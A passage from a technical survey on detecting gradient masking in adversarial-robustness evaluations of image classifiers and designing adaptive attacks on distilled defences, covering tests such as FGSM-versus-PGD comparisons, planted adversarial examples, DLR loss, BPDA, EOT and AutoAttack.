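Boytsov and colleagues did not establish how the front end masks the gradients. They traced the gradients through a ResNet-152 and found no infinite or undefined values. Only 10–30% of the values were below 0.01 in size, with or without the front end, so the numerical failure that affected defensive distillation is unlikely here. The training set-up suggests that the front end learned to make the attack fail. Because it hardly changes the image, it cannot move the classifier's decision boundaries far, and making the attack fail is the main way it can lower its adversarial training loss. This would be the shortcut that Tramèr and colleagues described, learned here against a multi-step attack.

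The only earlier case of gradient masking that Boytsov and colleagues found in a fully differentiable convolutional network came from privacy research. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) studied MNIST networks whose training clipped each example's gradient and added noise, to limit what the weights reveal about any one example. With strong noise and a high clipping threshold, one architecture resisted PGD on some images however many steps the attack took. The Boundary Attack, with an L2 limit of 1, succeeded on 98.3% of images against one of these networks, but on only 19.1% against the same architecture with ordinary training. A second architecture with the same settings did not resist PGD in this way.

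Boytsov and colleagues showed that a fully differentiable network, built from standard layers and without a change in temperature, can mask its gradients almost completely after very brief training. A designer who adapts a robust model to a new task before distilling it should therefore test the adapted teacher again. If the teacher's gradients are masked, a student trained to match them will copy gradients that contain little information about where the adversarial examples are.

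The result doesn't show that distilled students generally mask their gradients. The front end had no teacher to imitate and was trained in front of a frozen classifier, whereas training a student usually updates all its weights and can move its decision boundaries. Boytsov and colleagues could bypass the front end because the undefended classifier behind it was intact, but a distilled student contains no undefended copy of itself to attack.

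## Which tests show that an evaluation was misled by masked gradients?

Most tests for masked gradients compare attacks whose relative strength is known in advance. An attacker who may take more steps, use more information or change the image further can always do at least as well as one who may not, because the stronger attacker can ignore the extra power. If the model's measured accuracy is higher under the stronger attack, at least one attack missed adversarial examples that exist. Masked gradients often cause this, but so do software bugs.

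### Comparing attacks with one another

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours typical of models with masked gradients. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, and black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size succeed less than 100% of the time, and when there is a limit, raising it does not increase the success rate.

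For comparison, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) gives results in the order expected when gradients are not masked, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a variant of TRADES. The model's accuracy was 85.36% on unaltered images, 83.93% under black-box FGSM, 63.49% under white-box FGSM and 59.22% under 20-step PGD. Raising the number of PGD steps to 500 lowered accuracy only to 59.08%.

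*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports similar comparisons for networks that mask their gradients to different degrees. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with limits in units of 1/255. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs at random nearby points.

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM, 8 | PGD, 8 | PGD, 16 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8 | AutoAttack, 8 |
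|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples, limit 8 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| FGSM examples, limit 16 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Clipped weight updates | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature scattering | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

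The figures move in steps of half a point or a whole point, which suggests samples of only 100 or 200 images, so small differences are weak evidence.

If FGSM beats PGD, PGD has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Its steps may also have been too few or too small to reach the perturbation limit. Five steps of 1/255 cannot reach a limit of 8/255, while FGSM gets there in one step. On the network trained on FGSM examples, however, FGSM made images easier to classify, while PGD reduced accuracy to zero. That network's gradients are useless to a one-step attack, but it does not show the sign that Athalye and colleagues describe, which is a one-step attack beating an iterative one. Gomes therefore also treats a very large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks as suspicious. This check matters most for a paper that reports only FGSM.

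Black-box attacks should do worse than white-box ones, and Carlini and colleagues advise checking this image by image, because two attacks with equal success rates can succeed on different images. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) compares the two kinds of attack to look for masking in networks trained with TRADES, only some of which mask their gradients. For each combination of settings, it trains ten networks from different random seeds and looks for much higher accuracy under 10-step PGD, a white-box attack, than under Square Attack, a black-box one.

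A black-box attack can slightly outperform a white-box attack even when the defence does not mask gradients. Gomes's ordinary adversarially trained network, trained on PGD examples with a limit of 16/255, scored 38.0% under PGD and 36.0% under SPSA, a black-box attack. *Square Attack* (2019) reports that its random search beat the best white-box attack on a standard TRADES model, which many researchers had already attacked with no limit on computing time.

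Comparing black-box with white-box attacks can also miss masking. On the network with clipped updates, SPSA did far worse than PGD, as a black-box attack should, but the robust accuracy measured with PGD was still 11.5 points too high. For feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, SPSA and PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy, and AutoAttack gave one about 30 points lower than either. Gomes ran SPSA for only 15 iterations, and a weak black-box attack is a poor check on a weak white-box one. Randomness at test time can also defeat black-box attacks, as it did in Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles.

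Random search needs no gradients. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random points on each of about a hundred images. A sound gradient attack should succeed wherever random search does, because random noise is an extremely inefficient attack. In the earlier example of a linear model, the best change within 8/255 raises the score by 9.6. If the attacker picks the direction of each pixel's change at random, the score typically moves by about 0.17, which is 55 times less. So if noise succeeds where PGD failed, adversarial examples must be common around that image, and PGD should have found one. If noise fails, the evaluator learns almost nothing, because noise also fails against most undefended networks.

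### Changing the number of steps and the limit

An attack's success rate should rise with more steps and then level off. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to confirm that it no longer rises. They say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255. But a plateau doesn't rule out gradient masking, because the attack may have stalled before finding adversarial examples that exist. PGD's success rate against Boenisch and colleagues' MNIST networks levelled off after about 10 steps, even though the networks' gradients were masked.

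Raising the limit is more informative. Every image within 8/255 is also within 16/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit grows, and measured accuracy should fall a long way if the attack is working. In Gomes's table, doubling the limit lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 29.5% to 8.0%, but adversarial interpolation's only from 73.5% to 70.0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a violation of the expected pattern, in which the success of AutoAttack's version of PGD against a VGG-16 network did not rise steadily with the limit. Accuracy can also stay flat because the attack's steps are too small or too few to reach the new limit. Ten steps of 1/255 can change a pixel by at most 10/255, so an evaluator who raises the limit beyond that must also raise the step size or the number of steps.

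With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should reach zero, because the attacker can replace the image with a picture from another class. To run this test, an evaluator omits PGD's projection step but keeps pixel values valid. Adversarial interpolation failed, with 4.0% accuracy remaining. A defence can pass and still have masked gradients, because an attack that succeeds far from the original image may miss adversarial examples close to it. Feature scattering passed despite a 28.5-point gap between its PGD and AutoAttack results at 8/255. Boenisch and colleagues' masked networks also passed under Carlini and Wagner's attack, though several of the resulting "adversarial examples" for one network were entirely black.

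### The grey-image check

At an L∞ limit of 0.5, nobody needs to run an attack to know that a high accuracy is wrong. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let g be the image in which every value is 0.5. For any image x and any pixel j,

|xⱼ − 0.5| ≤ 0.5, so ‖x − g‖∞ ≤ 0.5

The attacker may therefore turn every test image into g. The model gives g a single label, k, so only images whose true class is k can remain correctly classified. With ten equally common classes, those are 10% of the test set, and robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. If the model instead chooses its label at random, answering k with probability qₖ, its expected accuracy on g is still Σₖ 0.1 · qₖ = 10%, because the probabilities sum to 1.

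The published figures for Sabre, a defence that researchers later broke, failed this check. The check works for any architecture and requires only a reported accuracy at a limit of 0.5 or more, not the weights or code. It applies only if the model must choose one of the ten classes. Papernot and McDaniel's revised distillation defence could instead label g an outlier, which they would count as a detected attack.

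Carlini and colleagues give a similar bound for L2 distance on MNIST. The median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so a claim that a defence raises the median distance to an adversarial example above 9 is not credible.

At smaller limits, the same reasoning applies only if two test images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel. Their midpoint is then within ε of both, and the model's label for it can match only one of the two classes. At 8/255, the limit that most papers report, the two photographs would have to be almost identical, so the check has little use.

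### Plots of the loss surface

A plot of the loss around an image x can show why an attack fails. The evaluator chooses two directions, d₁ and d₂, computes the loss at x + a·d₁ + b·d₂ for a grid of values of a and b, and draws the result as a surface. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses the sign of the gradient for one direction and random signs for the other. A simpler version follows the gradient direction alone. In Gomes's plots of this kind, an undefended network's loss climbs quickly and stays high, while a robust network's loss climbs slowly. A masked network's loss rises sharply very near the image and then drops, so a one-step attack overshoots the peak.

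In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used plots of the loss to find a cause of the masked gradients. The defence applies random changes to each image before classifying it. When they plotted the loss along one direction towards a known adversarial example and another at right angles to it, the surface was covered in spikes. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother, though a significant local minimum remained. Averaging over many random draws also smoothed it, leaving only small spikes. Randomness therefore caused much of the spikiness, so an attack that averaged its gradients had a better chance of succeeding.

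A smooth plot of the loss surface is much weaker evidence about gradient masking than a spiky one. The plot shows only two directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of a CIFAR-10 image, and adversarial examples may lie in others. Plotting a direction that leads to an adversarial example avoids this problem, but only if an attack has already found one. A flat surface is also ambiguous, because a saturated softmax produces one too.

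Some evaluators test the gradient numerically instead. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence, compares the slope that backpropagation gives in a random direction v with the slope measured from two nearby losses:

v · ∇ₓL ≈ (L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

The two differed by less than about 0.04 in 95% of cases, against a median gradient norm of 1.67, so the paper concludes that the defence does not mask its gradients. The check can rule out a wrongly computed gradient, such as one from a rounding step, but not a correct gradient that misleads the attack. In the one-pixel example of gradient matching, the student's slope at the image is exactly right, yet PGD never reaches the adversarial region.

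### Planting an adversarial example

All these tests depend on spotting something odd in the results. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead test the attack on a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is:

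1. Draw random points a little inside the limit (usually 999 of them) and one point at a corner of the permitted region, where every pixel has changed by the full ε.
2. Run all of these, and the original image, through every layer of the network except the last, and record the features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the image and its inner points and the other for the corner point. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
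4. Run the paper's own attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image.
5. As a baseline, try about as many random points as the attack used.

The corner point is within the limit and has a different label from the original image, so an attack that finds nothing has failed. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The earlier layers are unchanged, so any effect they have on the gradients remains. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones. An attack that fails because of very large logits, as FGSM did against defensive distillation, should therefore fail here too.

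Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations were all flawed, and 11 of those evaluations failed it. One of the 11 was for a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that is close to distillation, because a teacher guides the training. The original attack scored only 0.04 on the test because of a bug in how the evaluation code handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs using averages. The code let those averages change during the attack, which changed the model. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. More recently, the original evaluation of the ensemble defence that Zhang and colleagues studied passed the test on only 60% of images.

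The two flawed evaluations that passed did so for different reasons. One used an otherwise correct attack that aimed away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test missed this error because its new classifier is always right about the original image, which makes the two labels the same. The other evaluation, of feature scattering, passed because the test was too easy, with random points alone succeeding on more than 75% of images.

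Evaluators can make the test harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the corner point, which leaves fewer adversarial examples to find. One defence kept 32.32% accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under AutoAttack's version of PGD, and 0.71% under FAB, another attack in AutoAttack. As the test got harder, both versions of PGD succeeded less often, while FAB still succeeded every time. But even good attacks will fail if the test is too hard. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random search does much worse.

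An attack that fails the test can still break the defence, but the failure alone does not prove that the defence is weak. For four of the 13 defences, the improved attacks sharply reduced robust accuracy but still scored below 0.95, which suggests that stronger attacks exist.

Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test, one where the planted example must evade the detector and one where the example must trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should not pass both.

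### Indicators of Attack Failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) defines six indicators for detecting faults in an attack from the record of its run, and gives a remedy for each.

| Indicator | When it is triggered | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the image is exactly zero, or computing it gives an error | Replace the derivative of the faulty component with a usable approximation |
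| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over the model's randomness or over small random changes to the image |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that is not one | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss so far improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last 10 steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
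| Transfer failure | The example fools the surrogate model but not the target | Attack a closer approximation that includes every part of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit | Change the loss |

Before running a full attack, an evaluator checks the gradients and the stability of the predictions on a few images, because a fault in either would make the attack pointless. After the attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and runs the unconstrained attack if it finds none of these.

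Defensive distillation triggered the indicator for unavailable gradients, and it triggered the one for unconstrained attack failure on all ten images checked. Its measured accuracy fell from 95% to 1% when Pintor and colleagues computed the loss from the logits instead of the softmax. AutoAttack's two versions of PGD left 99% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with a loss based on logit gaps. The logit-based loss is not always better, though. On a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, it left 68% accuracy, while cross-entropy left 3%.

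One simple fault was running too few steps of PGD. An ensemble's original evaluation used 10 steps, and increasing this to 100 reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 0%. Silent success was widespread because the PGD code in four popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point instead of the best one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still found evaluations relying on unverified attack code, and introduced a benchmark that ranks implementations by how close they come to the best result.

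The indicator for unconstrained attack failure is hard to interpret when it is the only one triggered. Pintor and colleagues found that it was triggered for all six recent robust models they tested, on two to ten of the ten images, and concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. For one of these models, a 2019 defence by Carmon and colleagues, AutoAttack's two versions of PGD failed on three or four images. Gomes tested the same defence using plain PGD with no limit on the perturbation, and accuracy fell to 0%. The failures may come from the attack and its settings, and they don't show that the accuracy measured at 8/255 is wrong.

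This indicator is still worth checking because it can be the only one that detects a failure. In the one-pixel example, PGD is caught in a cycle, but the gradient exists, the loss is stable, and the best loss stops improving early, so the other indicators show no problem. PGD stays in the cycle even without the perturbation limit, so the unconstrained attack fails too, which triggers this indicator.

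### Measuring masking on a continuous scale

Gomes argues that masking is a matter of degree and proposes several measures of it. Four of them performed reasonably well:

- Gradient norm is the average size of the loss gradient at the image.
- FGSM–PGD similarity is the cosine of the angle between the changes that the two attacks make. It is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.
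- Linearisation error is the gap between a logit's value after a perturbation and the value that its slope at the image predicts, divided by the actual value.
- PGD collinearity is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations at successive steps of PGD.

| Training | Gradient norm | FGSM–PGD similarity | Linearisation error | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 3.85 | 0.04 |
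| PGD examples, limit 8 | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| FGSM examples, limit 16 | 0.742 | 0.07 | 11.28 | 0.08 |
| Clipped weight updates | 0.101 | 0.12 | 4.63 | 0.06 |
| Feature scattering | 0.021 | 0.48 | 2.01 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.022 | 0.45 | 2.97 | 0.30 |

Gomes prefers FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity. The gradient norm does not detect masking in feature scattering, which has almost the same norm as the PGD-trained network. But feature scattering's FGSM–PGD similarity is 0.48, well below the 0.65 to 0.77 of the published defences that showed no signs of masking.

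None of these measures separates masked networks from ordinary ones. The undefended ResNet-18 has the lowest similarity in the table, but it does not appear robust, because PGD breaks it completely. A low similarity is a warning only when the model also appears to resist attack. The values also depend on the architecture, so an evaluator needs a robust network of the same design for comparison. Gomes judged the measures partly by how well they tracked the gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, which is close to what FGSM–PGD similarity already measures.

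*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* uses a different quantity, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If PGD ends at the point xₖ and the gradient there is g, then

FOSC = max over permitted x′ of ⟨x′ − xₖ, g⟩

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is the further increase in loss that the gradient g at the attack's current point xₖ predicts if the attack could move anywhere within the limit around the original input x. For an L∞ limit of ε, and ignoring the bounds on pixel values, it equals ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xₖ − x, g⟩. It is zero when every pixel has moved as far as possible in the direction of the gradient, so a small value means that the attack has converged and a large one suggests masking. However, FOSC is also zero whenever g is zero, so it would miss masking in a saturated network, such as a defensively distilled one.

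*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses FOSC to screen models for gradient masking before running attacks, and reports that 92% of the flagged configurations did mask their gradients. This figure does not include any masked models that the screen missed.

### What each test requires

| Test | Access needed | Can a reader check it from the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step against iterative attacks | Weights | Yes, if the paper reports both |
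| Black-box against white-box attacks | Weights for one, queries for the other | Yes, if the paper reports both |
| Random search | Queries | Only if the paper reports it |
| More steps, larger limits, no limit | Weights, or queries for a black-box attack | Yes, if the curves go far enough |
| Grey-image check | None | Yes, if the paper reports a limit of 0.5 or more |
| Loss-surface plot | Queries that return probabilities, plus weights for the gradient direction | Only if the paper prints one |
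| Zimmermann and colleagues' test | Weights | Only if the paper reports a score |
| Indicators of Attack Failure | Weights, except that unstable predictions need only queries that return probabilities | Rarely |
| Continuous measures | Weights | Only if the paper reports them |

If a model has no released weights and no public service to query, readers can apply only the checks on published figures to the original model. These checks can expose a bad evaluation, but if a paper reports only one attack at one perturbation limit, readers have no results to compare.

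### Why passing the tests does not prove robustness

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may succeed even when none of their indicators is triggered.

A defence can also have gradients that look meaningful to people without being robust. When an attacker starts from a blank image and pushes the ensemble defence towards "cat", the image develops cat-like features. Robust models often behave this way, so the defence's developers took it as evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 62% to 11% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. They point to ME-Net, an earlier defence that also had interpretable gradients and little robustness. An attack that can change the image a lot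 can follow the broad shape of the loss and produce cat-like features, even when small-scale spikes in the loss stop an attack that must stay close to the original image.

A model can pass every test and have no robustness. Suppose someone adds a rule to an adversarially trained network that passes them all. Pixel values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the rule makes the model output its second-choice class whenever 100 chosen values match a secret pattern of odd and even numbers. Anyone who read the code would know the pattern and could immediately match it in any image by changing each of those values by at most 1, so true robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero. But a random image matches with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the rule has no gradient to reveal it. Standard attacks would therefore practically never trigger the rule, and the model would get the same test results as the original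 network.

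## How is an attack adapted to a distilled defence?

An adaptive attack begins with a study of the defence. For a distilled classifier, the attacker needs to know what the student network learned from, which loss it minimised, and what processing the program applies before and after the network runs.

### From hypotheses to an attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. For each defence, they read the paper and code and listed reasons the original evaluation might have missed adversarial examples. They then wrote a loss function based on the most likely reason, chose an algorithm to optimise it, and revised both after each attempt. They needed no new techniques. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack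 on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

Tramèr and colleagues prefer the simplest attack that works, because its failures are easier to diagnose. They group their other lessons into six themes. The table shows how each theme applies to a distilled student.

| Theme | For a distilled student |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence | Include every step before and after the student's network |
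| Target the important parts | Find the step or setting that stops the attack, such as a change of temperature |
| Adapt the objective | Aim at one wrong class at a time, or at the logits of an image from another class |
| Use a consistent loss | Choose a loss that is highest where the student is wrong |
| Try different optimisation methods | Follow PGD with attacks that search in other ways |
| Use a strong attack in adversarial training | Check the search that made the student's training examples |

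The last theme is mainly advice to defenders. In some of the thirteen papers, combining the defence with adversarial training produced a less robust network than adversarial training alone would have, because the training attack was too weak. Adversarial distillation carries the same risk.

### The whole defence and its important parts

The teacher is not used after training, so the defence consists of the student network s and any preprocessing step p. The attack should therefore raise L(s(p(x′)), y), not L(s(x′), y). An adversarial example made without accounting for p may stop working once p alters it. If p is differentiable, PGD can compute gradients through both p and s. One of the thirteen papers included no attack on its preprocessing and classifier together, although every operation in them was differentiable.

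If the attack on the whole defence fails, the evaluator changes one thing at a time and repeats the attack to find the part responsible. With defensive distillation, dividing the logits by the training temperature is enough to make accuracy under attack collapse. Removing the front end that Boytsov and colleagues trained from the gradient calculation has the same effect on their defence. Both changes take minutes, and neither alters the student's weights.

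The components of training are harder to isolate because soft labels, a gradient-matching term and adversarial examples all shape the same weights, and an evaluator cannot remove the effect of any one of them afterwards. To learn what each contributes, the evaluator has to train more students, leaving out one component at a time. Goldblum and colleagues made a similar comparison between students of ordinary teachers and students of robust ones.

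### A loss that rewards success

A loss is consistent if, whenever the limit contains a misclassified point, the point with the highest loss is misclassified. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition when there are more than two classes. Suppose an attack on a ten-class student can reach two points:

- At one, the correct class has a probability of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. The student is still right, and the cross-entropy is 1.66.
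- At the other, the correct class has 0.45 and a single wrong class has 0.55. The student is wrong, and the cross-entropy is 0.80.

Cross-entropy can be higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one, so an attack that maximises it can fail even with a better optimiser. This is most likely in students with soft outputs, such as those trained by a very uncertain teacher. Carlini and Wagner's logit-margin loss avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit.

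The margin loss grows in proportion to the logits, however, which can upset an attack that weighs the loss against the size of the change. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, remove the scale by dividing one gap between logits by another. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

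where z_π₁ is the highest logit and z_π₃ the third highest. If the correct class has a logit of 12 and the others have 8 and 2, the loss is −(12 − 8)/(12 − 2) = −0.4. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it at −0.4, while the cross-entropy falls from 0.018 to zero and its gradient vanishes. The denominator skips the second-highest logit because using it would make the loss −1 at every correctly classified point. A targeted version, for a chosen wrong class t, is

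Targeted-DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

DLR is positive only when the student is wrong, but it can rise without the input getting any closer to being misclassified. If the lowest logit in the example drops from 2 to −8, the loss rises from −0.4 to −0.2 while the gap between the top two classes stays the same. DLR also has little advantage over the margin loss against a constant rescaling of the logits in an L∞ attack, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient.

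In practice, DLR has been the safer choice. Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models, and the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. On one CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and 79.67% under an attack with cross-entropy, but 41.16% under the same algorithm with targeted DLR.

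Rescaling the logits doesn't make an attack succeed on every network with unusual logits. One of the thirteen defences had a top logit near 0 and the rest near −200, which reminded Tramèr and colleagues of defensive distillation. Dividing the logits lowered its accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The defence classified an image by finding the nearest of several fixed class centres, and the attack succeeded once its loss measured the distance to those centres directly.

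A targeted loss is often easier to write than an untargeted one. The evaluator runs it once for each wrong class, nine times on CIFAR-10, and keeps any success. Another option is to match the logits of an ordinary image x_t from a different class:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

This kind of matching works well against defences that reject inputs with unusual outputs, because the altered image gets the same outputs as an ordinary one. It is less promising against a student with real robustness, since adversarially trained networks make it difficult.

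### Components that block the gradient

Suppose a student rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. Call the rounding step q. Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for steps like this, which give PGD no gradient to follow. The program computes the student's output with the real q, but when it works back to the pixels it treats q as if it had left them unchanged:

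∇ₓL(s(q(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(s(u), y), evaluated at u = q(x)

The general form works on any layer fⁱ that has no derivative or a poor one. The attacker finds a differentiable function g with g(x) ≈ fⁱ(x), runs fⁱ on the forward pass and differentiates g on the backward pass. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Using g on the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker on one defence and useless on another. For a saturated student, g could be the softmax at the training temperature.

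A substitute for part of a defence has to resemble the part it replaces. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tried three substitutes for the step in a defence that encodes each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. Accuracy under attack was 18.5% with one that treated the encoding as the identity, and 3.7% with another, a small two-layer network trained to mimic the encoding.

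Randomness needs a different remedy. If the defence applies a random change t to each image, expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average over many such changes:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σₖ ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x))

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker draws n random changes at every step, averages the gradients and then updates the image. Running n separate attacks and averaging the finished images, as one of the thirteen papers did, is a mistake because if the separate attacks fail, their average will probably fail too. EOT also can't fix a badly chosen loss.

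Most students are deterministic and have no randomness to average over. But a similar average helps when the loss changes too sharply for the slope at one point to be useful. The attacker adds small random changes δ to the image and uses

g(x) = (1/M) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(x + δⱼ, y)

The one-pixel student from the discussion of gradient matching, with its margin of 4 − 0.1d + 0.1d³, shows the effect of averaging the slope over random changes to the pixel. At the unaltered pixel the slope is −0.1, so an attacker following it moves right, away from the adversarial region. Averaged over random changes with a standard deviation of 2, the slope is −0.1 + 0.3 × 2² = +1.1, so the attacker moves left. The averaged slope stays positive all the way to the adversarial region. A real image needs far more samples than one pixel. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 samples per gradient against k-winners-take-all, a defence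 that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

An attacker can also take the troublesome component out. If f is the defended student and f′ the same student with the component removed or replaced, the attack has two stages:

x′ = attack(f′, x), which succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y

The altered model f′ is used only to generate candidates, which count as adversarial examples only if they also fool the complete defence f. This works best when f and f′ are nearly identical, as when the component has little effect on the prediction. In another of the thirteen defences, a sigmoid followed by a logarithm did little except make the gradients numerically unstable, and removing both allowed the underlying network to be attacked directly.

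Attacks transferred from an independently trained network are much weaker. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best of these usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

### Several ways to search

Running PGD and two of its close variants adds little, because they tend to fail together. Evaluators gain more from an attack that starts elsewhere or uses different information. A decision-based attack, such as the Boundary Attack, uses only the predicted label c and solves

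minimise D(x′, x) subject to c(x′) ≠ y

At each step, the Boundary Attack proposes

x_new = (1 − r) · (x_old + η) + r · x

Here η is the random sideways step, and r is the fraction of the way the attack then moves towards x. Rounding and curved loss surfaces don't stop such an attack, though they may affect how many queries it takes. The attack must measure distance in the same norm as the claim under test, because an attack that minimises L2 can miss adversarial examples that satisfy an L∞ limit.

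Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size as it runs. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and, in a run of 100 steps, checks progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed. Each update also carries over part of the previous one.

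| Part | Search | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps | Failures of ordinary PGD due to a bad step size |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | Large logits, and cross-entropy that spreads probability over many classes |
| FAB | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes, looking for the smallest change that crosses the boundary | Adversarial examples that attacks on a loss miss |
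| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries | Gradients that mislead or do not exist |

APGD's large first steps are enough to solve the one-pixel example, where ordinary PGD got stuck in a cycle. Starting from the unaltered pixel with a step of 16, APGD moves to 8, then −2, then −8, where the student's margin is −46.4.

Each of the four attacks sometimes fails badly on its own. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best one on the same model, across 49 deterministic models. The largest gap was under 12 points for targeted DLR, but 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. Together, the four attacks gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

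AutoAttack can break defensive distillation. When Yao and colleagues ran it on a defensively distilled CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 4/255, accuracy fell to 2.85%. Against an adversarially trained network with the k-winners defence, at a limit of 0.031, its component attacks left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% separately, and 18.50% together. The attack with averaged gradients left 0.16% on a similar network. AutoAttack could not have found this weakness, because none of its components averages gradients over nearby points. It also does not use the teacher as a surrogate, evade a detector or bypass a front end. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

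### A worked example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A paper reports 50% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 student under 20-step PGD with cross-entropy, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The student classifies 85% of unaltered images correctly. Its teacher is a robust CIFAR-100 network with a new last layer, and the student learned to match the teacher's soft labels and input gradients on unaltered images. The evaluator has both networks' weights.

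The student's apparent robustness is doubtful even before the evaluator runs an attack. When Shafahi and colleagues moved a real robust network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 in this way, its robust accuracy was only 17.70%. A student can exceed its teacher, but this one never trained on adversarial examples, and matching slopes at isolated points is unlikely to account for another 30 percentage points. The evaluator lists what might have made PGD fail.

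| Hypothesis | Attack that tests it |
|---|---|
| PGD used too few steps or the wrong step size | APGD with 100 and then 1,000 steps, from several random starts |
| Large logits have saturated the softmax | The DLR loss, or cross-entropy with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000 |
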